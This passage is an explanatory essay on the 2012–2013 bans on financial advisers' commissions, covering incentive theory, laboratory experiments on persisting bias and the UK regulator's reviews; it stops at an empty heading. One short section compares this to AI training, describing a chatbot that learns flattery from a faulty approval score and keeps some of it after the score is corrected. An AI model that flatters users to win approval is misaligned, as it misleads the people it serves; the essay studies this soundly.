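# Does removing a misaligned incentive change how an adviser behaves? Evidence from the 2013 commission bans and from trained AI agents

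## The 2013 commission bans and what counts as better advice

Financial advisers recommend investments, pensions and insurance to people who mostly cannot judge the recommendations themselves. In the United Kingdom, advisers traditionally earned their living from commission, a payment from a product's provider to the adviser or platform that recommends or sells it. At the end of 2012 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the country's financial regulator, ended commission on new advice about retail investments, in a reform it called the Retail Distribution Review (RDR). By July 2013 the Netherlands and Australia had their own bans, and Israel had cut the commission on one class of funds by more than half.

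The FSA expected better advice once providers stopped paying for recommendations. Whether clients got it depends on the more general question of how an agent behaves after losing a misaligned incentive, which is a reward for conduct that the agent's client or designer does not want. AI developers face the same problem when they find that they have trained a model on a faulty score.

### How commission worked

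Clients of advisers on commission saw only one price, the charge on the product. Sokolinski (2023), in *Regulating Commission-Based Financial Advice*, gives an example from the Israeli fund market. An investor puts $100 into a fund that charges 2% a year. After a year, the fund manager has collected $2, pays 80 cents of it to the bank whose adviser referred the investor, and keeps $1.20. The investor gets no separate bill for the advice. Oxera, an economics consultancy that had studied the British reform for the FSA, wrote in its article *Retail Distribution Review* (2009) that many British clients may have thought the advice was free.

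British advisers could receive several kinds of commission. Initial commission was a percentage of the transaction, paid at the time of sale. On regular savings plans, the provider could also pay renewal commission each time the client paid a premium. Trail commission was a yearly percentage of the value of a lump-sum investment, which gave the adviser a reason to keep in touch with the client and recommend more products.

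Commission becomes a problem when an agent tells the customer which product to choose, as well as arranging the deal, and the customer has no good way to check the advice. Oxera did not object to commission as such, which estate agents and car dealers also earn. Product bias means recommending a product because of what it pays the adviser and not because it suits the client. For example, an adviser shows product bias if, for the sake of a 6% commission, they recommend a bond over a plainer fund that would suit the client better but pays no commission.

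The FSA first tried to address this through disclosure. From 2005 advisers had to give clients more information about their commission, including, until 2007, a menu that compared their rates with a market average. The FSA concluded that disclosure had not worked. Clients found the rates hard to follow, and many advisers made them even less clear by returning part of the commission as extra units in the product.

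### Why the regulator blamed it

The FSA's *Distribution of retail investments* (2009), the consultation paper for the reform, sets out the case for going further. Advisory firms' earnings could depend on the provider and type of product they recommended, which the FSA considered a conflict of interest that could harm clients and undermine trust in the industry. It expected the reform to reduce mis-selling, which means selling or recommending an unsuitable product, or charging for a service that the firm does not provide. To show how much money might be at stake, the FSA cited two earlier scandals. Firms had paid £2.7 billion in compensation over endowment policies, which people bought to pay off their mortgages, and £11.8 billion over pensions.

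Those sums measure the harm from mis-selling, and it is unclear how much of that harm commission caused. Oxera noted in the same year that the evidence for commission bias was mixed across products and that few people had tried to quantify the damage rigorously. *Financial services mis-selling* (2016), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, lists sales incentives as one of several causes, along with aggressive sales processes, weak internal controls and customers' limited understanding of complicated products. The largest recent British case involved payment protection insurance, for which firms paid at least £22.2 billion in compensation between April 2011 and November 2015. It was not an investment product, so the RDR would not have covered it.

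### What the reform changed and what it left alone

The final rules are in the FSA's 2010 policy statement, *Distribution of retail investments*, which has the same title as the consultation paper. From the end of 2012, a firm that advised retail clients on investments had to set its own scale of charges, show it to the client before giving advice, and agree the total with them. It could charge a fixed sum, an hourly rate or a percentage of the money invested. The client could still have the charge deducted from the investment, but the provider no longer set the amount. Firms could not accept commission even if they meant to pass all of it on to the client.

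The FSA also blocked several ways around the ban. Providers could not advance an adviser's fee and recover it from the client's investment over the following years, because the terms of the advance might sway the recommendation. They also could not credit a client with more than 100% of the sum invested, which made advice look free while providers recovered the money through higher yearly charges. Advisers could not set charges that favoured one type of product over another when either would suit the client.

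The rules for platforms, the services through which advisers and investors buy and hold funds, changed later, after the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had replaced the FSA. From 6 April 2014, a platform had to charge investors openly for its service instead of relying on payments from fund managers. The FCA's *Payments to platform service providers and cash rebates from providers to consumers* gave platforms until 6 April 2016 to move existing customers to the new charges.

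The ban left a good deal of commission in place. The FSA saw no case for extending it to pure protection insurance (life cover for a fixed term, critical illness cover and income protection) or to mortgages. Sales without advice also stayed outside the ban for the time being. Advisers could go on collecting trail commission for years on investments that clients had bought before the deadline.

In-house products are a harder case. A group that ran funds and also advised people to buy them had to state separate charges for the product and the advice, and could not let one subsidise the other to any significant extent over the long term. But the group still earned both charges when a client bought an own-brand fund, meaning one run by the same group as the adviser or platform that recommends it. The FSA conceded in 2009 that its rules might not have the same effect in such firms, and that their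 internal pay schemes might need more attention. In 2010 it made no new rules on how firms pay individual advisers.

The FSA did not remove every incentive from the fees that replaced commission. An adviser paid a percentage of the investment still earns more when the client invests more. The rules also let firms charge only those clients who went ahead with a recommendation. This practice, known as contingent charging, later became controversial.

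### Several reforms on one day

Any comparison of British advice before and after 2012 has to account for the other changes made alongside the commission ban. On the same date, the minimum qualification for advisers rose from Level 3 to Level 4 of the national framework, and the FSA estimated that about three quarters of advisers would have to study for it. Advisory firms faced one-off costs of £120 million for the qualifications and £1 million for designing the new tariffs. Firms also had to describe their advice as either "independent" or "restricted", and those that chose to remain independent expected to spend an extra five hours a week searching the market. If recommendations improved, the cause may have been the change in pay, the higher qualifications or the extra time spent searching.

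Studying the quarter of advisers who already held the higher qualification partly avoids this problem, because the exam changed nothing for them. But they came under the new disclosure rules on the same day they lost their commission, so a simple before-and-after comparison still cannot separate the effects of those two changes.

The Dutch, Australian and Israeli measures of 2013 differ from the British ban in useful ways. From 1 January 2013 the Netherlands banned commission on products that, according to the law firm CMS's *Extension of the prohibition on commission* (2013), included mortgages and disability insurance, which the British ban did not cover. Australia made its ban compulsory from 1 July 2013, together with a duty to act in the client's best interests, according to the regulator ASIC's *Future of Financial Advice (FOFA) reforms*. Israel did not ban commission, but in May 2013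 it cut the yearly rate on actively managed share funds from 0.8% to 0.35% and cut the rates on other funds far less or not at all.

The Israeli measure comes closest to changing only commission. Its drawback here is that Israeli law already forbade banks from paying advisers based on what they sold. The commission went to the bank, so the individual adviser had less to gain from it than a British adviser did.

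### Four things that can happen

When a regulator removes an incentive, the result may be any of the following, or a mixture.

- Advice is corrected: the adviser who used to recommend the bond with the 6% commission now recommends the plainer fund, because it suits the client.
- Misconduct moves to another action that still pays, which is displacement: a platform that can no longer earn commission from outside fund managers promotes its own-brand funds.
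- The old bias persists although nothing now pays for it: the adviser goes on recommending the same expensive funds out of habit or conviction.
- Other advisers take over: a bank closes its advice service and its clients go elsewhere, so that the average recommendation changes although no adviser has changed.

Displacement and replacement may both have occurred in Britain, though neither case is clear-cut. Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues found in *Best buys and own brands* that British platforms' lists of recommended funds favour funds from affiliated companies. Displacement would produce this pattern, but platforms may have favoured affiliated funds just as much before the commission ban, and only a comparison of the lists before and after it could settle the question. Oxera (2015) reported a significant fall in the number of British brokers, particularly in banking, which may be an example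 of replacement. But an assessment by Europe Economics, included in the FCA's *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014), attributed the banks' departure to a combination of factors and considered it debatable whether the RDR was responsible.

### What one would have to measure

The most convenient statistic is the mix of products that advisers sell. The FCA relied largely on it to judge product bias in 2014, and left the quality of advice for later study. But the sales mix can mislead. A client might have £10,000 in savings and £10,000 of credit card debt at 20% interest. Under commission, the adviser sells the client the bond that pays 6% commission. After the ban, the adviser instead sells a cheap index fund and charges £300 for the advice. The sales figures now show one fewer high-commission product and one more low-cost product, but in both cases the right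 advice was to pay off the debt. The FSA had said explicitly in 2009 that an adviser must recommend paying off debt, and sell nothing, where that is in the client's best interests.

The measure of better advice is suitability, which means whether a recommendation fits the client's needs, means and tolerance for risk after all charges are counted. A recommendation to buy nothing can also be suitable. Assessing suitability requires reading client files, which is slow and expensive.

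Complaints are easier to count, but they arrive late. Firms sold payment protection insurance in large volumes between about 1990 and 2009. Complaints about mis-selling of all kinds then tripled, from 0.9 million in 2010 to 2.7 million in 2014, and 2.3 million of the 2014 complaints were about payment protection insurance. The increase is therefore poor evidence that British selling got worse when the RDR came in. The National Audit Office pointed out that the FCA's figures on complaints to firms did not identify when the alleged mis-selling took place.

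Even a good measure of suitability would not fully separate the four outcomes. To tell correction from replacement, researchers have to follow the same advisers from before the ban to after it. Displacement will not appear in the products covered by the ban, so researchers also have to examine insurance, in-house funds and any other products that still pay advisers. Persistent bias is clearest in recommendations from which the adviser no longer gains anything.

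### The counterpart in AI

Developers train many AI models with a reward, a score that determines which of a model's outputs become more likely. This training produces a policy, which is the model's tendencies to act. These tendencies are stored in the model's parameters and remain after the rewards stop, so a faulty score can have lasting effects. For example, if a developer scores a chatbot's answers by how much users like them, the chatbot may learn to flatter.

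The developer can correct the score, but this changes the model only through further training, which some of the flattery may survive. Residual misalignment is unwanted behaviour that remains in a model after its developers have corrected the reward that produced it. It resembles an adviser continuing to recommend expensive funds after the commissions for them have stopped. However, an adviser knows about the commission and can stop pursuing it the day it ends, whereas a model in ordinary use receives no reward that anyone could withdraw.

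## What theory predicts when one payment is removed

Suppose an adviser can recommend one of three products. The adviser scores each product as half its value to the client plus the adviser's earnings from the sale, then recommends the one with the highest score. The weight of one half reflects how much the adviser cares about the client, whether out of conscience or fear of complaints.

Product A is a plain fund that pays the adviser nothing. Product B is worth much less to the client but pays a commission. Product C is an own-brand fund, on which the adviser earns a margin that the commission ban does not cover.

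| Product | Value to client | Adviser's pay before the ban | Score before the ban | Score after the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| C | 80 | 15 | 55 | 55 |

After the ban, the adviser switches from recommending B to recommending C, and the client gains 20 out of a possible 40. The adviser's character has not changed. Clients' interests still count for half, and the adviser still recommends the option with the highest score.

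The result depends on the numbers. If the margin on C were below 10, the adviser would switch to A after the ban and the client would gain the full 40. An adviser who weighted the client's value at 0.8 would recommend A even while B paid commission, so the ban would make no difference. If A also paid 30 in commission, it would score 80, so commission would do no harm.

Now suppose that years of selling B have convinced the adviser that it is worth 120 to clients. B then scores 60 after the ban, which still beats C, so the adviser keeps recommending it. If the regulator also abolished the margin on C, an adviser who knew B's real worth would switch to A, but this adviser would still recommend B because pay no longer contributes to its score. The mistaken belief therefore needs a different remedy from the one that corrects the move to C.

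### Effort moves to whatever still pays

The move from B to C is a case of displacement, and the standard economic account of it comes from work on agents with several tasks. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied an employer who can measure only part of what an agent does. In their model, pay motivates the agent to work and also directs the agent's attention among tasks. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

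The agent puts effort into each paid task until the reward for doing more would only just make up for the extra effort. When tasks compete for the same attention, raising the reward for one draws effort away from the others. An employer can therefore encourage a task either by rewarding it or by cutting the rewards for tasks that compete with it. The second is the only option when nobody can measure the task, which is roughly the position of a regulator who wants suitable advice.

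When one payment is removed, where the agent's effort goes depends on what other activities pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse this with an agent who can do personal business during working hours. The agent spends time on each private activity until another hour of it earns no more than another hour of the employer's work. If the employer pays less for that work, the agent spends more time on private activities.

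The same reasoning applies to an adviser who can sell either B or own-brand funds. Suppose that:

- each hour spent selling B earns the adviser 6;
- after *t* hours of selling own-brand funds, further time on them earns 10 − 2*t* an hour, because the easy sales come first;
- after *T* hours of work in total, further work costs the adviser *T*/2 an hour in fatigue.

With commission, the adviser spends 10 hours on B and 2 hours on own-brand funds, the point at which another hour on own-brand funds would earn 6, the same as an hour on B. After the ban, B earns nothing, so the adviser drops it and spends 4 hours on own-brand funds, where the next hour would earn 2 and cost 2. Time on own-brand funds has doubled although their margin has not changed, and total work has fallen from 12 hours to 4.

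Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that employers should restrict outside activities most tightly when they cannot measure and reward the main job well. A salesperson on commission can have more freedom than an official on a fixed wage, because the commission gives the salesperson a reason to keep doing the employer's work. This implies that a regulator who bans commissions for financial advisers has more reason than before to restrict their other sources of income.

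The model also predicts that a flat fee can work better than a bonus when part of the job is hard to measure. For example, a homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but has trouble measuring courtesy or attention to detail. A bonus for punctuality would draw all the builder's attention to punctuality, so the homeowner does better to pay a fixed sum. This depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people enjoy work up to a point and will do some of it without a bonus. An adviser who works only for a bonus would do little for a flat fee.

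They cite studies of the electronics industry, where firms tended to employ their own sales staff instead of independent representatives when individual sales were hard to measure. This fits the theory, but it shows how firms organise selling, not how salespeople behave after part of their pay is removed.

In 2009, Oxera expected providers in Britain that could no longer pay commission to look for other ways to influence advisers, and thought some might buy advisory firms outright. In the three-product example, a provider that bought an advisory firm would turn its product from a B into a C, like the affiliated funds that British platforms favour.

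### Paying someone to find clients and advise them

Commission also pays for the useful work of finding clients. Inderst and Ottaviani (2009), in *Misselling through Agents*, modelled a firm whose agent has to look for customers and then tell them whether the product suits them. The firm cannot observe either activity directly. It sees whether the agent made a sale and sometimes learns later, for instance through a complaint, that the sale was unsuitable.

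The firm pays a salary, plus a commission on each sale, and withholds both if it detects an unsuitable sale. Suppose the salary is 100, the commission is 25 and the firm detects half of all unsuitable sales. If the product has a 60% chance of suiting a client, selling it carries a 20% risk of losing all pay. The agent's expected pay from the sale is then 80% of 125, or 100, the same as the salary for advising the client not to buy. The agent therefore recommends the product whenever its chance of suiting the client is above 60%. If the firm doubles the commission to 50, this threshold falls to one third.

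The ratio of commission to salary sets the standard of advice. With no commission, the agent would risk losing the salary on every doubtful sale and gain nothing from the good ones. Mis-selling would stop, but the agent would also have no financial reason to look for clients.

The size of a commission is a poor guide to how much harm it does, because firms that want better advice do not necessarily pay less commission. A more careful agent turns more people away, so each remaining sale has to pay the agent more to make the search for customers worthwhile. The firm then has to raise the salary even faster to keep the ratio of commission to salary down. Inderst (2010) found a related result for an agent whom the firm can dismiss, with higher commissions going with a higher standard of advice, up to a limit.

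Because the British reform left individual advisers' pay to their firms, a firm that sells its own funds could keep the sales incentives in this model. Where sales pay disappears, some people may stop getting advice. Oxera noted that advisers had been subsidising small investors with income from larger ones, and called clients' willingness to pay for advice "really the key question". A study of the clients who remained would not detect this loss.

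### When commission can improve advice

The most direct theoretical case against a ban is in a draft by Inderst and Ottaviani (2010), *How (Not) to Pay for Advice*. Their adviser chooses between recommending a basic product (or no purchase), which suits most clients, and a premium product, which suits a minority and may carry a commission. An unsuitable recommendation harms the adviser, for example through a fine or a damaged reputation.

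If the commission is *t* and the cost of an unsuitable recommendation is *c*, the adviser recommends the premium product whenever the probability that it suits the client is above

*q*\* = 1/2 − *t*/(2*c*).

Without commission the threshold is one half, so the adviser recommends whichever product is more likely to suit the client. With a commission of 40 and a cost of 100, the threshold falls to 0.3. Once the commission is as large as the cost, the adviser recommends the premium product to everyone.

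Commission can also have a benefit, because the adviser decides how much effort to put into learning about the client, and commission can increase that effort. Suppose the premium product suits 30% of clients, an unsuitable recommendation costs the adviser 100, and finding out for certain which product suits a client costs 35.

- **No commission.** An adviser who does not investigate recommends the basic product and is wrong 30% of the time, at an expected cost of 30. Investigating would save 30 and cost 35, so the adviser does not bother. Seven clients in ten get the right product.
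- **A commission of 40.** Without investigating, either recommendation has an expected payoff of −30. With investigation the adviser makes no mistakes and earns 40 from three clients in ten, which averages 12. The gain of 42 exceeds the cost of 35, so the adviser investigates and every client gets the right product.
- **A commission of 80.** Recommending the premium product to everyone now has an expected payoff of 10, and investigation would raise it only to 24. The adviser does not investigate, and three clients in ten get the right product.

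A moderate commission helps because it makes the adviser unsure which product to recommend, which gives the adviser a reason to find out. Inderst and Ottaviani prove more generally that, when clients understand the adviser's incentives, the arrangement with the largest total gain for the provider, adviser and client includes some commission and somewhat biased advice. But in their basic model, a single provider sells the premium product and sets its price so high that the client is no better off than without advice. The result is therefore a weak argument for commission if the aim is to protect clients.

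*Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2011) adds a second provider. When both providers have the same costs, they offer equal commissions, which cancel out, so recommendations are as suitable as they would be without commission. When one provider has lower costs, it can afford to pay more, and the adviser sends it some clients whom the two products suit almost equally well. This saves resources as long as the adviser cares enough about suitability. A ban removes the adviser's reason to consider the difference in costs, so the lower-cost provider loses business.

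That argument holds only if commission reflects low production costs. In the three-product example, B pays the most and is worth the least, and the FSA was concerned about products like B. When a provider funds commission through high charges on a poor product, the commission doesn't reflect efficiency. These two models also leave out displacement, because the adviser has no product C to turn to once commission is removed.

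### What clients are assumed to know

In the three-product example, the client accepts the recommendation. In Inderst and Ottaviani's models, clients also cannot check a recommendation for themselves, but the models differ on whether clients understand why the adviser might be biased.

In *Misselling through Agents*, wary clients never see how the firm pays its agent, but they correctly infer how reliable the advice is and adjust what they will pay. Suppose a product is worth 100 to a client whom it suits and −50 to anyone else. A client who knows that recommendations are right 80% of the time will pay up to 70, but only up to 40 if they are right 60% of the time. The firm therefore bears part of the cost of its mis-selling. But even wary clients cannot tell which recommendations are bad, so some still end up with the wrong product.

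Naive clients believe that commission has no effect on the advice. Inderst and Ottaviani show how a provider can profit from this belief. Suppose a client expects a 20% chance of being told to buy the premium product, when the true chance is 50%. The adviser cuts the fee for advice by £10 and the provider raises the product's price by £50. The client expects to break even, but on average pays £25 more for the product to save £10 on the advice. This trade stays profitable until the fee reaches zero, which would explain why so much advice looks free.

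Whether a ban is a good idea depends largely on whether we assume clients are naive or wary. A ban makes naive clients better off because it stops providers from exploiting their naivety, but if clients are wary, it may only reduce the adviser's incentive to investigate. *Financial Advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) likewise finds that conflicts of interest are most harmful when consumers are not wary enough.

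Some evidence suggests that many clients do not fully allow for an adviser's motive. Inderst and Ottaviani cite a 2003 European Commission survey in which 79% of respondents in Finland, 75% in Austria and 65% in Germany trusted the advice of financial institutions. Trust alone does not prove naivety, since some of that advice may have deserved it. They also cite an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in which people guessed the number of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who could inspect it closely. Guesses were 28% higher when advisers were paid for high guesses than when they were paid for accurate ones. People who fully allowed for the adviser's motive would not have been misled that much. Oxera's impression that many British clients thought advice was free also suggests naivety, so the naive version of the model is probably closer to the truth for Britain.

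### Advisers who cannot afford to change their minds

In the theories of Holmstrom and Milgrom and of Inderst and Ottaviani, agents respond to a new pay scheme by recalculating their best action. A trained AI model does not do this when its developers correct its reward, and human advisers may not simply do it either. Chen and Gesche (2016), in *Persistent bias in advice-giving*, propose that advisers want to appear incorruptible to themselves and others, and that this desire can sustain a bias after the payment stops.

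An adviser who recommended product B while it paid commission may have done so for the commission, or because they honestly thought B was a good product. After the ban, a similar client comes in. If the adviser now recommends A, they will find it hard to believe that their earlier advice was honest, because only the commission has changed. If they recommend B, they can still believe it. They will recommend B again if seeing themselves as honest matters more to them than the harm of another bad recommendation.

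In the three-product example, suppose that the adviser would lose 30 in self-respect by abandoning B. After the ban, A scores 20, C scores 25 and B still scores 30, so the adviser keeps recommending B. This does not require the adviser to believe that B is worth more than 60.

Chen and Gesche report an experiment whose results fit this account, and they relate it to the RDR in a shorter article, *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice* (2016). If they are right, the bias should be strongest among advisers who used to take commission and absent among those who started advising after the ban. Advisers should also find it easier to stop recommending B if they have a respectable excuse, such as a rise in B's charges.

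Self-image could also produce the sincere but mistaken adviser who thinks B is worth 120. In the experiments in *Bribing the Self* (2020), advisers who knew about their commission before they evaluated two investments gave more biased recommendations than advisers who learned of it only after making up their minds. Knowing early seems to have let them convince themselves that the investment that paid the commission was better. An excuse such as a small rise in charges would not change this adviser's recommendation, because B's score of 60 would still be ahead of C's 55. Only evidence that B was worth less than 110 would change it.

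### Predictions to check against the evidence

| Model | After a ban on commission | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Several tasks (Holmstrom and Milgrom) | Effort moves to whatever still pays | More sales of own-brand funds and of products outside the ban |
| Finding and advising clients (Inderst and Ottaviani) | Less mis-selling and less search for clients, unless firms keep their own sales bonuses | Fewer people getting advice |
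| Paying for advice, naive clients (Inderst and Ottaviani) | Less biased advice, and clients who are better off | Visible fees and cheaper products |
| Paying for advice, wary clients (Inderst and Ottaviani) | Less bias, but also less investigation | Fewer recommendations of specialised products, including to clients they suit |
| Competing providers (Inderst and Ottaviani) | No change if commissions were equal; otherwise low-cost providers lose business | Shifts in market share that follow earlier differences in commission |
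| Self-image (Chen and Gesche) | Advisers who took commission keep recommending the same products | Bias among established advisers but not among new ones |

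## Laboratory experiments in which the adviser's bonus is withdrawn

Advisers may keep recommending an expensive fund after a ban because the provider still rewards them indirectly, or because the clients who stayed are the ones the fund suits. An experimenter can exclude most such explanations by deciding who gets a bonus, withdrawing it, and testing whether the same people's advice on the same products recovers. The advisers have no own-brand fund to switch to and no new advisers join, so displacement and replacement cannot occur.

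### One bonus and two clients

Chen and Gesche ran an experiment of this kind, with subjects acting as advisers. The advisers compared three lotteries, presented as investments. They knew each lottery's possible payouts and how likely each payout was, but their clients knew neither. One lottery was so risky that only a risk-seeking person should want it, meaning someone who would rather toss a coin for £20 than take £11 for certain. The other two were safer.

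Each adviser made three decisions:

1. They recommended a lottery to a first client. Chance determined which advisers could earn a small bonus by recommending the risky one. The control group had no such offer.
2. They chose a lottery for themselves, with no bonus for anyone.
3. They recommended a lottery to a second client, again with no bonus.

| Share picking the risky lottery | Advisers with the early bonus | Control group |
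|---|---|---|
| First client | More than half | About 4% |
| Own choice | Almost three times the control rate | Just under 10% |
| Second client | 23% to 30% | Almost none |

The range in the last row comes from a discrepancy between Chen and Gesche's two accounts. Their short article on the experiment gives 30%, but the paper gives 22.9%. The lower figure fits better with the paper's abstract, where they write that the bonus group picked the risky lottery "up to six times more often" than the control group, since six times the control group's 4% is 24%.

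If we take the rate for the first client as 50%, the bonus raised risky recommendations by about 46 percentage points. For the second client, the gap between the groups was still about 19 points, or 26 on the higher figure. So roughly two fifths to three fifths of the bias remained after the bonus was withdrawn.

The bonus must have caused this lasting difference, because chance determined who could earn it. Gamblers and people who care little about clients should be about equally common in both groups. Both groups also saw the same lotteries and made the same decisions in the same order, so boredom or familiarity cannot explain the gap. Comparing advisers who went for the bonus with those who turned it down would give much weaker evidence, because those who went for it would include everyone who liked the risky lottery anyway. Studies of real advisers often face that problem, since people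 who are comfortable with commission may seek out jobs that pay it.

### Why the advisers did not change back

Chen and Gesche attribute the result to self-image, the advisers' wish to appear incorruptible. Advisers who had cynically taken the bonus should have gone back to a safer lottery when their own earnings were at stake. Many did not, which supports this explanation but also fits others.

One possible explanation for why advisers keep recommending the risky lottery after the bonus is withdrawn is that people dislike contradicting themselves, whether or not money was involved. The bonus would then matter only because it led advisers to recommend the risky lottery once. An experiment could test this by dropping the bonus and having the computer preselect the risky lottery for the first client. Advisers who left the selection alone would have no corruption to hide. If they still recommended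 the risky lottery to the second client, a wish for consistency would be enough to explain the result.

Another possible explanation is anchoring, in which the bonus draws attention to the risky lottery and advisers then judge the other lotteries against it. Anchoring should also affect advisers who refused the bonus, whereas self-image should not, because those advisers have already shown that they cannot be bought.

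Advisers may also have come to think that the risky lottery was good. This explanation is hard to separate from Chen and Gesche's, because they believe advisers protect their self-image partly by changing their minds about which option is best.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that an adviser's bias can persist after the bonus is withdrawn, but much weaker evidence about why. Chen and Gesche's study is still a working paper, first issued in June 2016 and revised in October 2017. No one seems to have replicated it directly.

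### When the adviser learns about the commission

The timing experiments in *Bribing the Self*, by Gneezy, Saccardo, Serra-Garcia and van Veldhuizen, are better evidence that commission changes advisers' opinions. Some advisers learned of their commission before evaluating the investments, and others learned of it afterwards but before making their recommendation. Those who learned of it earlier were more biased. Greed alone cannot explain the difference, because both groups knew about the commission when they made their recommendation.

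The bias disappeared when the researchers left advisers with no way to justify it. In real investment advice, advisers can usually justify a biased recommendation, because nobody knows which fund will do best and there is nearly always something to say for the expensive one. An adviser would find it much harder to justify telling a client with credit card debt at 20% to buy a bond before paying off the debt.

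Two of the same researchers, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), report larger follow-up experiments in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, with 9,323 advisers who chose between two products for a client. The first product paid $2 with a probability of 60%. The second paid $2 with a probability of either 80% or 40%, and advisers knew only that these two probabilities were equally likely. They then saw the result of one random draw from the second product.

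If the draw pays nothing, the chance that the uncertain product is the good version falls from 50% to 25%. The product is then worth $1.00 to the client on average, against $1.20 for the other product. An adviser with a 15-cent commission on the uncertain product can earn it only by costing the client 20 cents on average.

In the first experiment, 152 advisers learned which product paid the commission before they saw the draw, and 147 learned it afterwards. When the commission conflicted with the client's interest, the advisers who saw the draw first gave better advice. When there was no conflict, the order made no difference. Advisers' stated beliefs followed a similar pattern. After an inconvenient draw, their estimates stayed closer to the starting point, as if they had given the draw less attention.

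Saccardo and Serra-Garcia then let advisers choose whether to see the draw or the commission first. Among 712 people who said they worked in finance, insurance or law, 55% chose to see the draw first, compared with 45% of a general online sample. In the general sample, 30% would give up 5 cents, a third of the commission, to see the draw first, and 41% would do so to see the commission first. The latter group may have wanted the freedom to deceive themselves.

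The researchers overruled a quarter of the advisers' choices at random, to separate the effect of seeing the commission or the evidence first from the character of the people who chose each order. Among advisers who got the order they wanted, those who saw the commission first recommended the product that paid it 19 to 20 percentage points more often in cases of conflict. There was no gap among those who did not get the order they wanted. Character therefore mattered, but people who wanted to be selfish were less selfish when they had to look at the evidence first. Raising the stakes a hundredfold did not significantly change the effect of the order, although the commission was still only $15.

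If commission biases advisers partly when they first evaluate a product, a later ban may not undo that bias. An adviser who studied a fund in 2010, knowing that it paid a high commission, may still overrate it in 2013. Funds launched after the ban pay no commission, so advisers' first opinions of them should be sounder. This suggests that any lasting bias should be concentrated in products that advisers already knew when commission ended. It also suggests asking advisers to reassess those products from scratch, or giving the job to someone who never learned how much commission the products paid.

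None of the experiments on timing withdrew the commission and then asked for more advice, so an experiment that combined timing with withdrawal would be more convincing. Researchers could tell half the advisers about a bonus before they rank Chen and Gesche's lotteries and the other half afterwards, then withdraw the bonus from everyone and ask for advice again. If the bonus works by distorting first opinions, less of the bias should remain among the advisers who ranked the lotteries before learning of it.

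Getting people to commit to a judgment early does not always help. In the experiments in *Mis-Nudging Morality*, people who had done some work could overpay themselves for it, and asking them beforehand what wage they thought should be paid did not stop them. Perhaps this is because a person can judge correctly what is fair and still take more. An early evaluation may protect clients from advisers who would otherwise fool themselves, but it will probably do little about advisers who know that the product is bad.

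### From one session to a career

Chen and Gesche concluded from their experiment that bans on commission "might take considerable time to be effective", because professionals have been exposed to commission for years. This is plausible, but an experiment with two clients per adviser cannot show how long a bias lasts. It might be gone by the tenth client or the next day. Researchers would have to bring the same advisers back repeatedly to measure how fast it fades.

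It is also unclear whether years of commission would leave a stronger bias than one small bonus. A professional who has recommended the same fund to hundreds of clients has more to be embarrassed about, and has had longer to come to believe in it. But professionals also see some funds do badly, hear clients complain, and see colleagues recommend something else. In the experiment, advisers saw the second client before they could learn from any such feedback. Data on professionals' own investments are needed to tell whether they believe in what they sell.

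The payment also ended differently. In the laboratory, the bonus was absent the second time, whereas the British regulator gave years of notice and a public explanation, and most advisers had to study for a new exam. This may have given advisers a respectable reason to change their recommendations, since they could say that the new rules or training had made them reconsider. Or it may have made an abrupt change more embarrassing by drawing attention to what commission had been paying for. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

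### A fine withdrawn from day-care centres

Removing an incentive does not always restore the old behaviour. The best-known example outside the laboratory involves parents who were late to collect their children from day care. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late.

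For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six randomly chosen centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. At the start of week 17 these centres cancelled the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks. The other four centres never had a fine. The following figures are averages across centres.

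| Late arrivals per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

The fine doubled lateness, and cancelling it brought no improvement. Gneezy and Rustichini prefer the explanation that parents learned from the fine how the centre would punish lateness. The contract gave the closing time but no penalty for missing it, so parents who were often late might have worried that the centre would eventually do something drastic, such as exclude the child. Once the centre announced a fine, they could infer that this was the worst that would happen, and 10 shekels was less than a babysitter earned in an hour. Lateness rose gradually over three or four weeks, as one would expect if parents were testing how the centre would react.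 After the fine ended, they still had no reason to fear anything worse.

Advisers may be learning in the same way. Chen and Gesche's subjects may have taken the bonus as a sign that the experimenters considered the risky lottery reasonable to recommend, and nothing later corrected that impression. Real advisers who sold expensive bonds for years may have learned how rarely clients object. They would still know this after a ban, even if they had no self-image to protect and judged the bonds accurately.

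The comparison is limited because the centres introduced the fine to discourage lateness, whereas commission rewards the conduct that regulators want to stop. If parents had cared only about the money, cancelling the fine should have made them even later. They did not regain the restraint they had shown before the fine, though four weeks is a short time to look for such a change.

An attempt to reproduce the first half of the finding failed. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, described the day-care situation to people in an online survey and asked how late they expected to be. People expected to be less late when there was a fine, and the fine did not change their moral view of lateness in the way the original explanation would suggest. A survey is a weak test, because respondents were predicting their own behaviour and could not learn over several weeks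 how a centre would treat them. Still, the failure is a good reason not to assume that small fines generally backfire. It is less relevant to withdrawing incentives, because the reported results concern only what happens when a fine begins.

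## What the official reviews of the UK ban found

In the laboratory, many advisers kept recommending the risky lottery after their bonus was removed. The British regulator had promised in 2011 to review what its reform achieved. The FCA commissioned the first review from Europe Economics, a consultancy, which reported in December 2014.

Europe Economics used the FCA's data, market research and interviews with firms. It also drew on a consumer survey, an estimate of whether demand for advice exceeded advisers' capacity, the views of senior executives, and the FCA's checks on how firms were applying the rules. None of this involved testing whether a sample of recommendations suited the clients.

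### A step in the sales figures

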